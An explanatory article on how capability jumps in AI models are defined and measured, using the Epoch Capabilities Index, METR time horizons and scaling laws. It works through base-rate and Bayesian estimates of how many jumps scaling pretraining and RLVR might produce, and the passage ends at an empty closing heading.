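# How Many Sudden Capability Gains to Expect from Scaling Pretraining and Verifiable-Reward Reinforcement Learning

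## What is a capability jump, and how is one measured?

A capability jump is a gain in artificial intelligence (AI) that puts the best available model well ahead of the earlier trend. These models are mostly large language models, which read and write text and computer code, and they have improved for years as developers used more computing power to train them. A new model usually beats the last one by about as much as people expected, but occasionally one arrives ahead of the trend. Forecasters disagree about how often this will happen as developers scale up two kinds of training, pretraining and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They disagree partly because writers use "jump" to mean at least four different things.

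### How the two kinds of training work

In pretraining, a model works through a very large collection of text, sometimes with images or other data, and predicts each next piece from the pieces before it. After each prediction, the training program compares the model's predicted probabilities with the piece that actually followed and calculates a penalty for bad guesses, called the "loss". It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the right piece would have been slightly more likely. Nobody teaches the model chemistry directly, but predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook well requires something that works like a knowledge of chemistry, so broad ability grows as the loss falls.

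RLVR trains a pretrained model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and the checker make up an RL environment. The model attempts the same task many times, the checker scores each attempt, and the training program makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

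RLVR only works if some attempts succeed. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is under 0.2%, and training almost never has a success to reinforce. So RLVR starts with what a model can already do occasionally, and the model begins to solve harder tasks as the easier ones become routine.

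*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) reports that by October 2025 all major general-purpose models had gone through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The gains were most striking where answers were easy to check. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% in roughly the first ten months of 2025, largely without bigger training runs. A model's score also depends on how much computing power it gets while answering. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "inference-time scaling" for letting a model generate intermediate steps before its final answer, and credits the technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

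### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to past training runs, that relates the resources used to the resulting loss. In the best-known early version, from 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of training compute (the number of calculations in the run), with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and the next tenfold increase cuts 11% from what is left. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added in 2022 that model size and the amount of data should grow together, and that the loss approaches a floor.

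These curves are smooth, which is one reason to expect few jumps from pretraining alone: if a developer raises compute at a steady rate, the loss falls at a predictable one. They concern loss, though, and most people care about what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, related the two with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

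Here k is how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, where the models in each family shared a training recipe but differed in scale. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

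Better algorithms raise b, and their effect can also be expressed as compute. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models, which equals the effect of multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Effective compute is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A run that uses four times the compute of an older one, with algorithms six times as efficient, has 24 times the effective compute. The sixfold figure is very rough. The plausible range runs from no gain to about fiftyfold a year, depending on which Llama family is used to estimate k.

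The same inputs give a rough estimate of how much compute a jump requires. Ho and colleagues put the frontier trend at 0.55 units a year, which at k = 0.168 corresponds to effective compute growing about 26-fold a year. A developer would need roughly five times the effective compute expected on trend at a given date to be six months ahead, and about 26 times to be a year ahead. The paper does not state these multiples, which follow from its central estimates and carry all of the uncertainty in k. Still, with multiples this large, an ordinary algorithmic improvement, such as one that saves 30% of compute, does not register as a jump.

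### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual tests don't stay useful long enough to measure a trend over several years. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far better. Two strong recent models might both get nearly everything right on an old test of common sense. To measure progress over a longer period, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests, or benchmarks, into one score.

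The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. If enough students sat more than one paper, the overlap shows which papers were hard, and from that an examiner can put all the students on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The method fits all the C, D and α values together to reproduce the recorded scores as closely as possible. The 2025 version by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute figures, so when the resulting capabilities rise in a nearly straight line over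 time, that trend isn't an assumption of the method.

The slope makes a large difference to how progress looks. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

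The same ten-point gain adds 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on ARC-AGI, so someone who tracked only ARC-AGI would report a jump.

The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the scale is linear in theory, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. Old models' scores can shift a little when new results are added to the fit. A single number also hides specialisation. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that relies on images. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version of the index, the AECI, with its own scale.

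### The time horizon

The other main measure is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues at the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long a skilled human needs, regardless of how long the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks, and a smaller share of longer ones.

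*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon. METR has software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks, usually with about four attempts per task, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks where those measurements were missing or unusable, it uses an expert's estimate instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks repeatedly. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, taken from the same curve.

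Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have sped up since 2024. Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so that is the chart on which to look for jumps. The horizon and the ECI agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon.

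However, equal distances on the chart do not always represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the time a human needs to do it. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A modest improvement that carried a model through the 2-to-30-minute range could look like a jump on the chart. They also warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will level off again or rise steeply for tasks longer than the current ones.

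The horizon also varies by field. METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics resemble those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A jump on METR's chart, which covers software and research tasks, may therefore not occur in other fields.

### Steps, jumps, slope changes and emergence

A **capability step** is a gain of fixed size. Ho and colleagues measure progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", which is convenient because many people have used both models and have a feel for the difference. But the unit doesn't measure how quickly a gain happened. The distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is 0.56 units on their scale, almost exactly the trend's gain in a year. A field that stays on that trend takes a predictable step of about that size every year.

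A **capability jump** is a gain that puts the best model a stated number of months or years ahead of the earlier trend. The number has to be stated because jumps of at least one month are common, but jumps of two years or more may never have happened.

A jump is a **level shift** if progress then returns to its old rate, so that the new trend line runs parallel to the old one at a higher level. A **slope change** is a lasting change in the rate of progress. The two can occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought both a one-off rise and a trend two to three times as fast. A slope change can also occur without a jump. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to their own data and found that the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in the spring of 2024, a fit that doesn't require any single model to stand out.

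Bends in a capability trend are hard to detect while they are happening. When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

**Emergence** is the sudden appearance of one skill. For example, a model family may be unable to add three-digit numbers at one size but able to at the next. The overall index may still stay on trend, because one new skill barely changes an index built from dozens of benchmarks.

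Progress in 2025 up to August, for example, included large steps and perhaps a slope change, but no jump of the size that Greenblatt (2025) had been watching for. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* recalls that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, with horizons reaching eight hours by August if developers scaled up reinforcement learning and got much larger training runs to work. Developers did scale up, and horizons doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

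### How many months ahead of trend?

The size of a jump is the gap between a model's score and the trend's prediction for its release date, divided by the trend's yearly slope:

years ahead of trend = (score − trend prediction) / yearly slope

Multiplying by 12 converts the jump from years to months. The trend has to be fitted to earlier models only, because including the new model pulls the line up towards it and makes the measured jump smaller.

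Points mean little by themselves, but dividing them by the slope of the trend converts them into time. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) did this for Anthropic's index and calculated that a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between two models, on a trend of 29 points a year, is about three weeks of progress. On a slower trend of 10 points a year, the same gap would be two months.

Suppose an index has been rising by 16 points a year, and developers release a new best model every six months. In this example, one step is 12 points, the distance between two well-known older models.

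| Month | Best score | Trend prediction | Gap in points | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 107 | 108 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 12 | 117 | 116 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 18 | 123 | 124 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 24 | 133 | 132 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 30 | 140 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | 149 | 148 | +1 | +0.75 |

The score rises by 49 points in three years, enough for four full 12-point steps, but no model is ever a month ahead of trend. The number of jumps is therefore zero under any sensible threshold. Forecasts of "four big advances" and "no sudden gains" would both have been right.

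If the model in the last row, month 36, scored 160 instead, it would be 12 points above the line. At 16 points a year, that is nine months of progress, which counts as one jump with a threshold of six months but none with a threshold of a year. If progress then returned to 16 points a year, the best model in month 48 would score 176 against a prediction of 164, again nine months ahead. Counting this as a second jump would be a mistake, because the lead comes from the first.

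A change in slope is harder to count correctly. If the rate doubles to 32 points a year from month 30, the best model scores 156 by month 36, six months ahead of the old line, and is a full year ahead by month 42. No release stood out from the ones just before it, but anyone still using the old line will record a jump that keeps growing. If the new slope is r times the old one, the lead over the old line grows by r − 1 months each month. Counting jumps carefully therefore requires fitting a bent line as well as a straight one before attributing a gain to a single model.

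The right baseline isn't always obvious. Epoch AI tested eight trend shapes, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. For any one metric, several of the accelerating curves predicted later data about as well as the best shape did. A model far above a straight-line trend can still be on trend if progress is accelerating.

For time horizons the formula needs logarithms, because it is the number of doublings that grows steadily:

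months ahead = doubling time in months × log2(measured horizon / predicted horizon)

### Do single skills appear suddenly?

The dispute over emergence began with results that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022. On certain tasks, including some arithmetic, models scored no better than chance until they passed some size, after which scores rose steeply. Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. If abilities arise this way, a smooth scaling law for loss is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

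Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness came largely from the scoring. Many of the tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Take an answer with ten parts, all of which have to be right, and let a model's accuracy on each part improve steadily:

| Accuracy on each part | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
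| 98% | 82% |

The left column rises evenly for most of its length, while the right column stays near zero and then rises steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers to give partial credit based on how many symbols were wrong, the steep rise became gradual.

The reply is convincing about the underlying ability and makes sudden benchmark gains much less mysterious, but those gains still matter in practice. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a user who needs all ten parts right sees the tool go from never working to usually working. Under the ECI formula, a model can likewise go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI with 13 ECI points of ordinary progress.

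The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged" because leading models succeed at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in an image. When capabilities are this uneven, some skill is nearly always going from useless to useful. An observer who counts each of these changes as a jump will find sudden gains every month, whatever the aggregate trend. A gain in one skill, however striking, is therefore too narrow a basis for counting a capability jump.

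### How release dates can make a jump

All of these measurements date a model by its release, and the developer chooses when to release it. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by a steady 16 points a year, and the developer usually releases each model eight months after finishing it. If it releases one after only two months, that model will look six months, or 8 points, ahead of trend to the public, even though progress inside the company has not sped up. A real jump can also go unseen if the developer keeps the model to itself or releases only a smaller, cheaper version that falls on the old trend line.

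How often companies release models also affects the measured trend. A fit that weights every release equally gives more weight to periods with many releases, and frequent small updates can look like faster progress. Epoch AI corrects for this by drawing a straight line between successive record-setting models and using one value per day, so each month counts the same however many models came out in it. Its main conclusions held with and without the correction.

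The correction can't help with models that nobody outside the company has seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argued that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single step change at Claude Mythos, but that this pattern no longer fits once the company's internal models are added to the chart. Outsiders can rarely check such claims. METR got unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic still redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

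### How worn-out tests can hide a jump, or invent one

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. On ARC-AGI, with the difficulty and slope given above, a model at ECI 165 should score 98.4% and a model at 175 should score 99.8%. Those ten points are half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but they would raise the score by only 1.4 percentage points, a difference that mislabelled questions could easily hide. The same gain from 140 to 150 would raise the score by 47 percentage points. So a real jump may not be visible near the top of a test. Chance can also look like a jump there, because one or two lucky answers greatly change the estimated capability. Epoch AI guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%.

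The time horizon had this problem in early 2026, when METR's task suite was nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from roughly five hours for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete.

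The formula gives very different answers about whether Opus 4.6 was a jump, depending on which of METR's doubling times we use for the trend. The table below assumes Opus 4.5 was on the trend line, at the 320 minutes METR had estimated for it.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon | Months ahead, if 12 hours is right | Months ahead, if 66 hours is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 7.0 hours | 5 | 21 |
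| 131 days (since 2023) | 8.0 hours | 2.5 | 13 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 9.7 hours | 1 | 8 |

If the true value was instead 5.3 hours, at the bottom of the interval, the model had made no progress and was two and a half months behind on all three trends. These are rough calculations from METR's and Cotra's figures, since Opus 4.5 also had a wide interval. The spread matters because, with a threshold of six months, the central estimate gives no jump on any of the trends, while the top of the interval gives one on all of them.

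Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, that increase equals 83 days of progress, though the model had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR doubled the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more, to 31, but had measured human times for only five of them.

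Trends in time horizons are more robust than estimates for single models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would cancel out of any comparison with the trend if it shifted every model equally, but not if it affected one model more than the rest. At a 131-day doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals more than five months of progress on the trend.

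## How is an expected number of jumps calculated, and when does it fall below one?

The expected number of jumps is the average count over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of no jumps in the next three years, a 25% chance of one and a 5% chance of two. The expected number is 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.35. This figure summarizes the forecast in a form that other people can compare with their own. It means little without a size threshold and a period, because "0.35 jumps of at least a year by the end of 2029" and "0.35 jumps of at least a month by next summer" are very different forecasts.

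Forecasters commonly calculate an expected number of jumps either by multiplying the past rate of jumps by the length of the forecast period or by listing possible jumps and adding up their probabilities.

### Multiplying a base rate by a period

A base rate is how often an event has happened per year in a comparable record. The calculation is short:

expected number = jumps per year × years

Greenblatt estimated the rate of trend-breaking breakthroughs, the largest and rarest kind of jump, in a footnote to *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post from Redwood Research, the AI safety nonprofit where Greenblatt works. Greenblatt counts perhaps two massive breaks in the last 20 or so years. One is deep learning at substantial scale, starting with AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The other, which Greenblatt marks with a "maybe", is the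 scaling up of generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1 in 2018. Greenblatt left out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which probably pushed 2025 somewhat above trend but weren't a massive break.

Two events in 20 years make one per 10 years. Greenblatt adds in the footnote that one per 20 years or one per 7 years would also be sensible readings of the evidence. Greenblatt gives only these yearly rates, and the other columns below follow from them.

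| Rate | Expected number in three years | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 20 years | 0.15 | 14% |
| 1 per 10 years | 0.30 | 26% |
| 1 per 7 years | 0.43 | 35% |

The last column needs an assumption about how the events are spread over time. The usual one is a Poisson model, in which a breakthrough is equally likely at any moment and one breakthrough doesn't affect the chance of the next. At one per 10 years, each month has a chance of about 1 in 120. The chance that 36 months all pass without a breakthrough is (119/120)^36, or about 74%, which leaves 26% for at least one. With ever shorter intervals the calculation settles on a simple formula, where μ is the expected number:

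chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−μ)

At μ = 0.30, the model gives a 74% chance of no breakthroughs, 22% of exactly one and a little under 4% of two or more.

The only hard part of the calculation is estimating the rate, and one problem is deciding which events count as jumps. Dropping the "maybe" and counting only AlexNet gives Greenblatt's lower rate, while counting reasoning models as a third case gives a rate close to the higher one. Adding or removing a single event therefore changes the answer by half.

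The rate also depends on when the window starts. Starting at AlexNet gives two events in 13 years, or 0.15 a year, but this overstates the rate because the window was chosen to begin with an event. Starting in 1990 gives about 0.06 a year if nothing before AlexNet qualifies. The footnote dates from September 2025. Extending its window to the present lowers the expected number over three years from 0.30 to 0.28 if nothing since then counts as a massive break, or raises it to 0.42 if one event does.

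A constant rate is also questionable because the field is growing so quickly. Far more people and computing power go into AI research now than in 2005, which might mean more breakthroughs per year. But the trend is also steeper, so a discovery has to be bigger to put a model a year ahead of it. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and two events are too few to tell.

### How much can two events support?

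Even if everyone agreed on the count and the window, two events would leave the true rate very uncertain. A field averaging 0.05 breakthroughs a year could easily produce two in 20 years by luck, and so could one averaging 0.2.

Bayesian statistics gives a way to put numbers on this. It starts from a prior, a spread of plausible rates before seeing the data, and updates it on the events observed. A common choice for event rates is the Jeffreys prior, which has little influence once there is much data. In effect it adds half an event to the count and nothing to the years. With two events in 20 years, the updated spread is a Gamma distribution with these parameters:

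rate ~ Gamma(2 + 0.5, 20) = Gamma(2.5, 20)

The probability distribution for the rate of breakthroughs has an average of 2.5/20, or 0.125 a year, with 95% of the probability between about 0.02 and 0.32. Over three years, the expected number is therefore between 0.06 and 0.96. Both ends of that range are unlikely but possible. If the true rate were 0.32 a year, we would expect six or seven breakthroughs in 20 years, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about 5%. If it were 0.02 a year, the chance of seeing two or more in the same period would be about 6%.

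| Events counted in 20 years | Average rate per year | Average expected number in three years | 95% range for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.23 | 0.02 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.53 | 0.13 to 1.20 |

The averages are slightly higher than simple division would give because of the extra half event. With two events, there is only about a 2% chance that the true rate is high enough to give an expected number above one over three years, and about a 16% chance over five years. An expected number below one is therefore fairly secure for breakthroughs this large over a short period, although the exact figure is very uncertain. The range reflects only chance variation in when events happen, and it would be wider if it also included doubts about which events belong on the list.

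### Adding up the candidates

The other method looks forward. A forecaster lists the specific things that could cause a jump in the period, gives each a probability of doing so, and adds the probabilities:

expected number = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

Suppose the list has three entries, each with a 20% chance over three years: a pretraining run that returns much more than expected, a sudden improvement in RL environments, and a new training method. (These probabilities are invented.) The expected number of jumps is 0.6.

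Adding the candidates' probabilities gives the expected number of jumps even if the candidates depend on one another. Each candidate contributes one jump if it happens and none if it doesn't, so its average contribution is its probability, and averages can be added whether or not the candidates are related. This is useful because the dependence is hard to estimate. For example, a cut in AI investment would make every candidate less likely at once, but a forecaster doesn't have to know by how much, as long as each 20% already averages over the good and bad cases.

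Each entry in the sum must represent a separate possible jump. If a developer puts a better pretrained model and better RL environments into one release, and that release is a year ahead of trend, that is one jump, and a forecaster who counted both improvements would count it twice.

Each candidate jump also has to be big enough to count. Some observers thought that AI companies had been botching their largest training runs and would leap ahead once they stopped. Greenblatt replied that even a fourfold gain in effective compute is only about half a year of progress, and that it's hard to imagine gaining more than that by avoiding mistakes. (The figures from Ho and colleagues gave a similar rate, roughly fivefold for six months.) This candidate might just qualify under a six-month threshold, but it adds almost nothing to the sum if the threshold is one year.

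Lists like this can produce estimates that are too low or too high. They leave out whatever nobody has thought of, and in 2010 few forecasters would have listed AlexNet. But the listed candidates are usually exciting, which makes them easy to overrate. Greenblatt, for example, later judged that he had been too bullish about scaled-up reinforcement learning at the start of 2025. Forecasters can check their total against the base rate. If a list of massive breakthroughs adds up to two over three years while the historical rate gives 0.3, the forecaster needs a good reason to think the next three years will be about seven times as eventful as the past.

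### Why an expected number is not a probability

An expected number of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of a jump. The three 20% candidates show how far apart the two can be:

| How the candidates are related | No jumps | One | Two | Three or more | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one can happen | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.6 | 60% |
| Independent | 51% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 0.6 | 49% |
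| All three happen or none do | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0.6 | 20% |
| Poisson model with the same average | 55% | 33% | 10% | 2% | 0.6 | 45% |

At most one jump can happen if, for example, developers have the money to pursue only one of the three seriously. All three might happen together if they share a cause, such as AI systems suddenly becoming much better at AI research. The expected number of jumps is the same in each row, but the chance of at least one jump is three times as high in the top row as in the "all or none" row.

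The chance of at least one jump is never higher than the expected number of jumps, so an expected number of 0.3 means the chance is at most 30%. But the expected number doesn't set a minimum for that chance. For example, an 80% chance of no jumps and a 20% chance of ten gives an expected number of 2.

Both patterns occur in the history of technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected 38 trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), from the height of buildings to the brightness of lamps, and looked for points well ahead of the earlier trend. It counted a point as a discontinuity if it put the technology at least 10 years ahead, and as a large one if it put it at least 100 years ahead. It called a discontinuity robust if it clearly departed from a well-formed trend. The table compares the share of trends that had at least one discontinuity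 with the share a Poisson model would predict from the average count.

| Kind of discontinuity | Total found | Average per trend | Poisson prediction | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 2.3 | 90% | 53% |
| Large | 39 | 1.0 | 64% | 39% |
| Robust | 20 | 0.53 | 41% | 42% |
| Large and robust | 14 | 0.37 | 31% | 32% |

The Poisson model fits the robust discontinuities almost exactly, but it fits the full set badly because discontinuities cluster in some trends and are absent from others. This clustering depends partly on the choice of baseline. Two measures of Royal Navy ship size account for 17 of the 88 discontinuities if the expected path is linear or exponential, but for none if it is hyperbolic, a curve that accelerates faster than an exponential.

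The same could happen with AI. If a forecaster isn't sure whether progress is accelerating, and counts every release above the old trend line, much of the expected number may come from a single scenario in which that line is wrong. The chance of any jump is then much lower than the Poisson formula gives. With a high threshold and a carefully fitted trend, the formula is a reasonable approximation.

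### How much of the rate belongs to scaling?

A base rate for all breakthroughs is too high for a forecast about scaling. Greenblatt's two cases are new methods taking hold. Before AlexNet, most image-recognition systems didn't use deep neural networks, and before GPT-1, generative pretraining wasn't the standard way to build a language model. Developers who now scale up pretraining and RLVR are extending methods that already work, and jumps from doing that are only a share of all jumps:

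expected number from scaling = jumps per year × years × share due to scaling

At one breakthrough per 10 years, a share of one half gives 0.15 over three years, and a share of one tenth gives 0.03.

Two cases say even less about the share than about the rate. It isn't even clear how to classify them, since scale was part of both stories. AlexNet ran on graphics chips, which made it practical to train a much larger network, and Greenblatt describes the GPT-1 case as "scaling up generative pretraining". Applying a Jeffreys prior to the share, which here adds half a case to each side, gives these averages:

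| Cases classed as scaling | Average share | Expected number from scaling in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| GPT-1 only | 1/2 | 0.15 |
| Both | 5/6 | 0.25 |

The top row fits the question best because neither method was established when its breakthrough began. But even in that row, the 95% range for the share runs from near zero to about two-thirds. The calculation mainly shows that anyone claiming a share near 100% needs a separate argument for it.

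Scaling's share of jumps probably also depends on how large a jump must be to count. A developer could get six months ahead of trend by spending several times as much on training as everyone expected, but money alone is less likely to be enough to change the course of the field for years. So scaling's share of massive breakthroughs shouldn't be applied to jumps of a few months, where its share may be much higher.

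Applying the restriction to the list of candidates is more direct. In the example above, removing the new training method leaves two candidates at 20% each, which lowers the expected number from 0.6 to 0.4.

### What pushes the number below one?

A high threshold, a short period, few separate chances and a small share of jumps due to scaling can bring the expected number below one. The table shows how the expected number over three years depends on the frequency of jumps and the share due to scaling.

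| How often jumps of the chosen size happen | All due to scaling | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Once in 2 years | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Once in 5 years | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Once in 10 years | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The expected number of jumps over three years reaches one only if scaling produces at least one jump every three years on average. At Greenblatt's central rate, reaching one would take a decade even if scaling caused every breakthrough, and two decades if it caused half of them.

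The threshold has the largest effect, and a stricter definition can lower the number by more than a factor of ten. Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) estimated how often technologies in general improve in sudden leaps. AI Impacts had chosen trends because they looked likely to contain discontinuities, so its frequencies are closer to an upper bound than an average. Sempere instead took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read up on each, and judged that 12 had a big discontinuity. Assuming a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust discontinuities, the rate is 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

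Sempere estimated a yearly rate from the number of years before each technology with a big discontinuity had its first one. Sempere counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, and left out printing. The times ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which gives a rate of about 1% a year. Sempere warned that this conversion assumes a constant rate, but there might be a minimum delay after an invention or a different rate in each generation.

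For AI, Sempere used his judgment to raise both figures, to a 30% chance that the field ever has a large and robust discontinuity and, if it does, a chance of about 2% a year. Over three years, the expected number is 0.30 × 0.02 × 3, or about 0.02, compared with 0.30 from Greenblatt's rate. The two forecasters may not disagree about AI, because Sempere's discontinuity, a century of progress at once, is a very different event from Greenblatt's.

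A comment under the post shows how hard it is to get even a few years ahead of a steep trend. The commenter imagined a secret American project that had spent about $1 trillion when the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million. Given how fast training compute was growing then, spending ten thousand times as much would have put the project a little under four years ahead. That is well short of the 10 years AI Impacts required for even a moderate discontinuity. AlexNet also fell short of 10 years on AI Impacts' measure, which compared its error rate with the previous two years of the same contest. The first event on Greenblatt's list of massive breaks isn't on AI Impacts' list.

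The number of separate chances for a jump is the number of different developments that could each put a developer ahead, and counting every model release can easily overestimate it. If three developers each release a new frontier model twice a year, there will be 18 releases in three years, and a 5% chance per release would give an expected 0.9 jumps. But the number of separate chances is probably much smaller than 18, because the developers use similar chips and methods and quickly copy each other's successes. Once one of them has released a model a year ahead of trend, the others can match it without producing another jump.

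### Has any forecaster published this number?

None of the forecasters who come closest has published an expected number of jumps from scaling pretraining and RLVR over a stated period.

Greenblatt's rate covers only the most massive breakthroughs, from any cause. Redwood Research's later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecasts faster progress, partly because Greenblatt expected a large increase in training compute that year, mostly for pretraining. It says we should expect some models to be "decently large jumps", but doesn't give a size or frequency.

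Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the chance of an algorithmic breakthrough at "maybe like 8%/yr", as quoted in a comment under *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI*. At that rate, the expected number over three years is 0.24 and the chance of at least one is 22%, which is close to the result from Greenblatt's rate. But Kokotajlo was thinking of new methods, such as models that keep learning after release, which a forecast about scaling leaves out.

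Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) forecasts the size of scaling steps. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2028 might have about 20 times the effective pretraining compute of those from 2026, and expects a smaller step from 2028 to 2031. Neither step is necessarily ahead of trend. Nesov adds that algorithmic advances can happen suddenly at any time, but doesn't say how often.

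The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) predicts when AI will reach certain milestones by extrapolating smooth curves for effective compute, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. The model does not count jumps. Its uncertainty is in the slopes and end points of the curves, so a sudden gain can appear only as a steeper slope, if at all. To estimate how fast the programming speed-up was growing, the group treated Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the long-term trend on Anthropic's index, as if it had come out on the date when the trend would have reached its score. That is a sensible way to estimate a long-run slope, but it removes the departure from the trend that a count of jumps is meant to measure.

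The three-year figures above, including the 0.05 to 0.25 for scaling, are therefore derived from these forecasters' inputs, and none of the forecasters has endorsed them.

### Fast progress and serious risk with fewer than one jump

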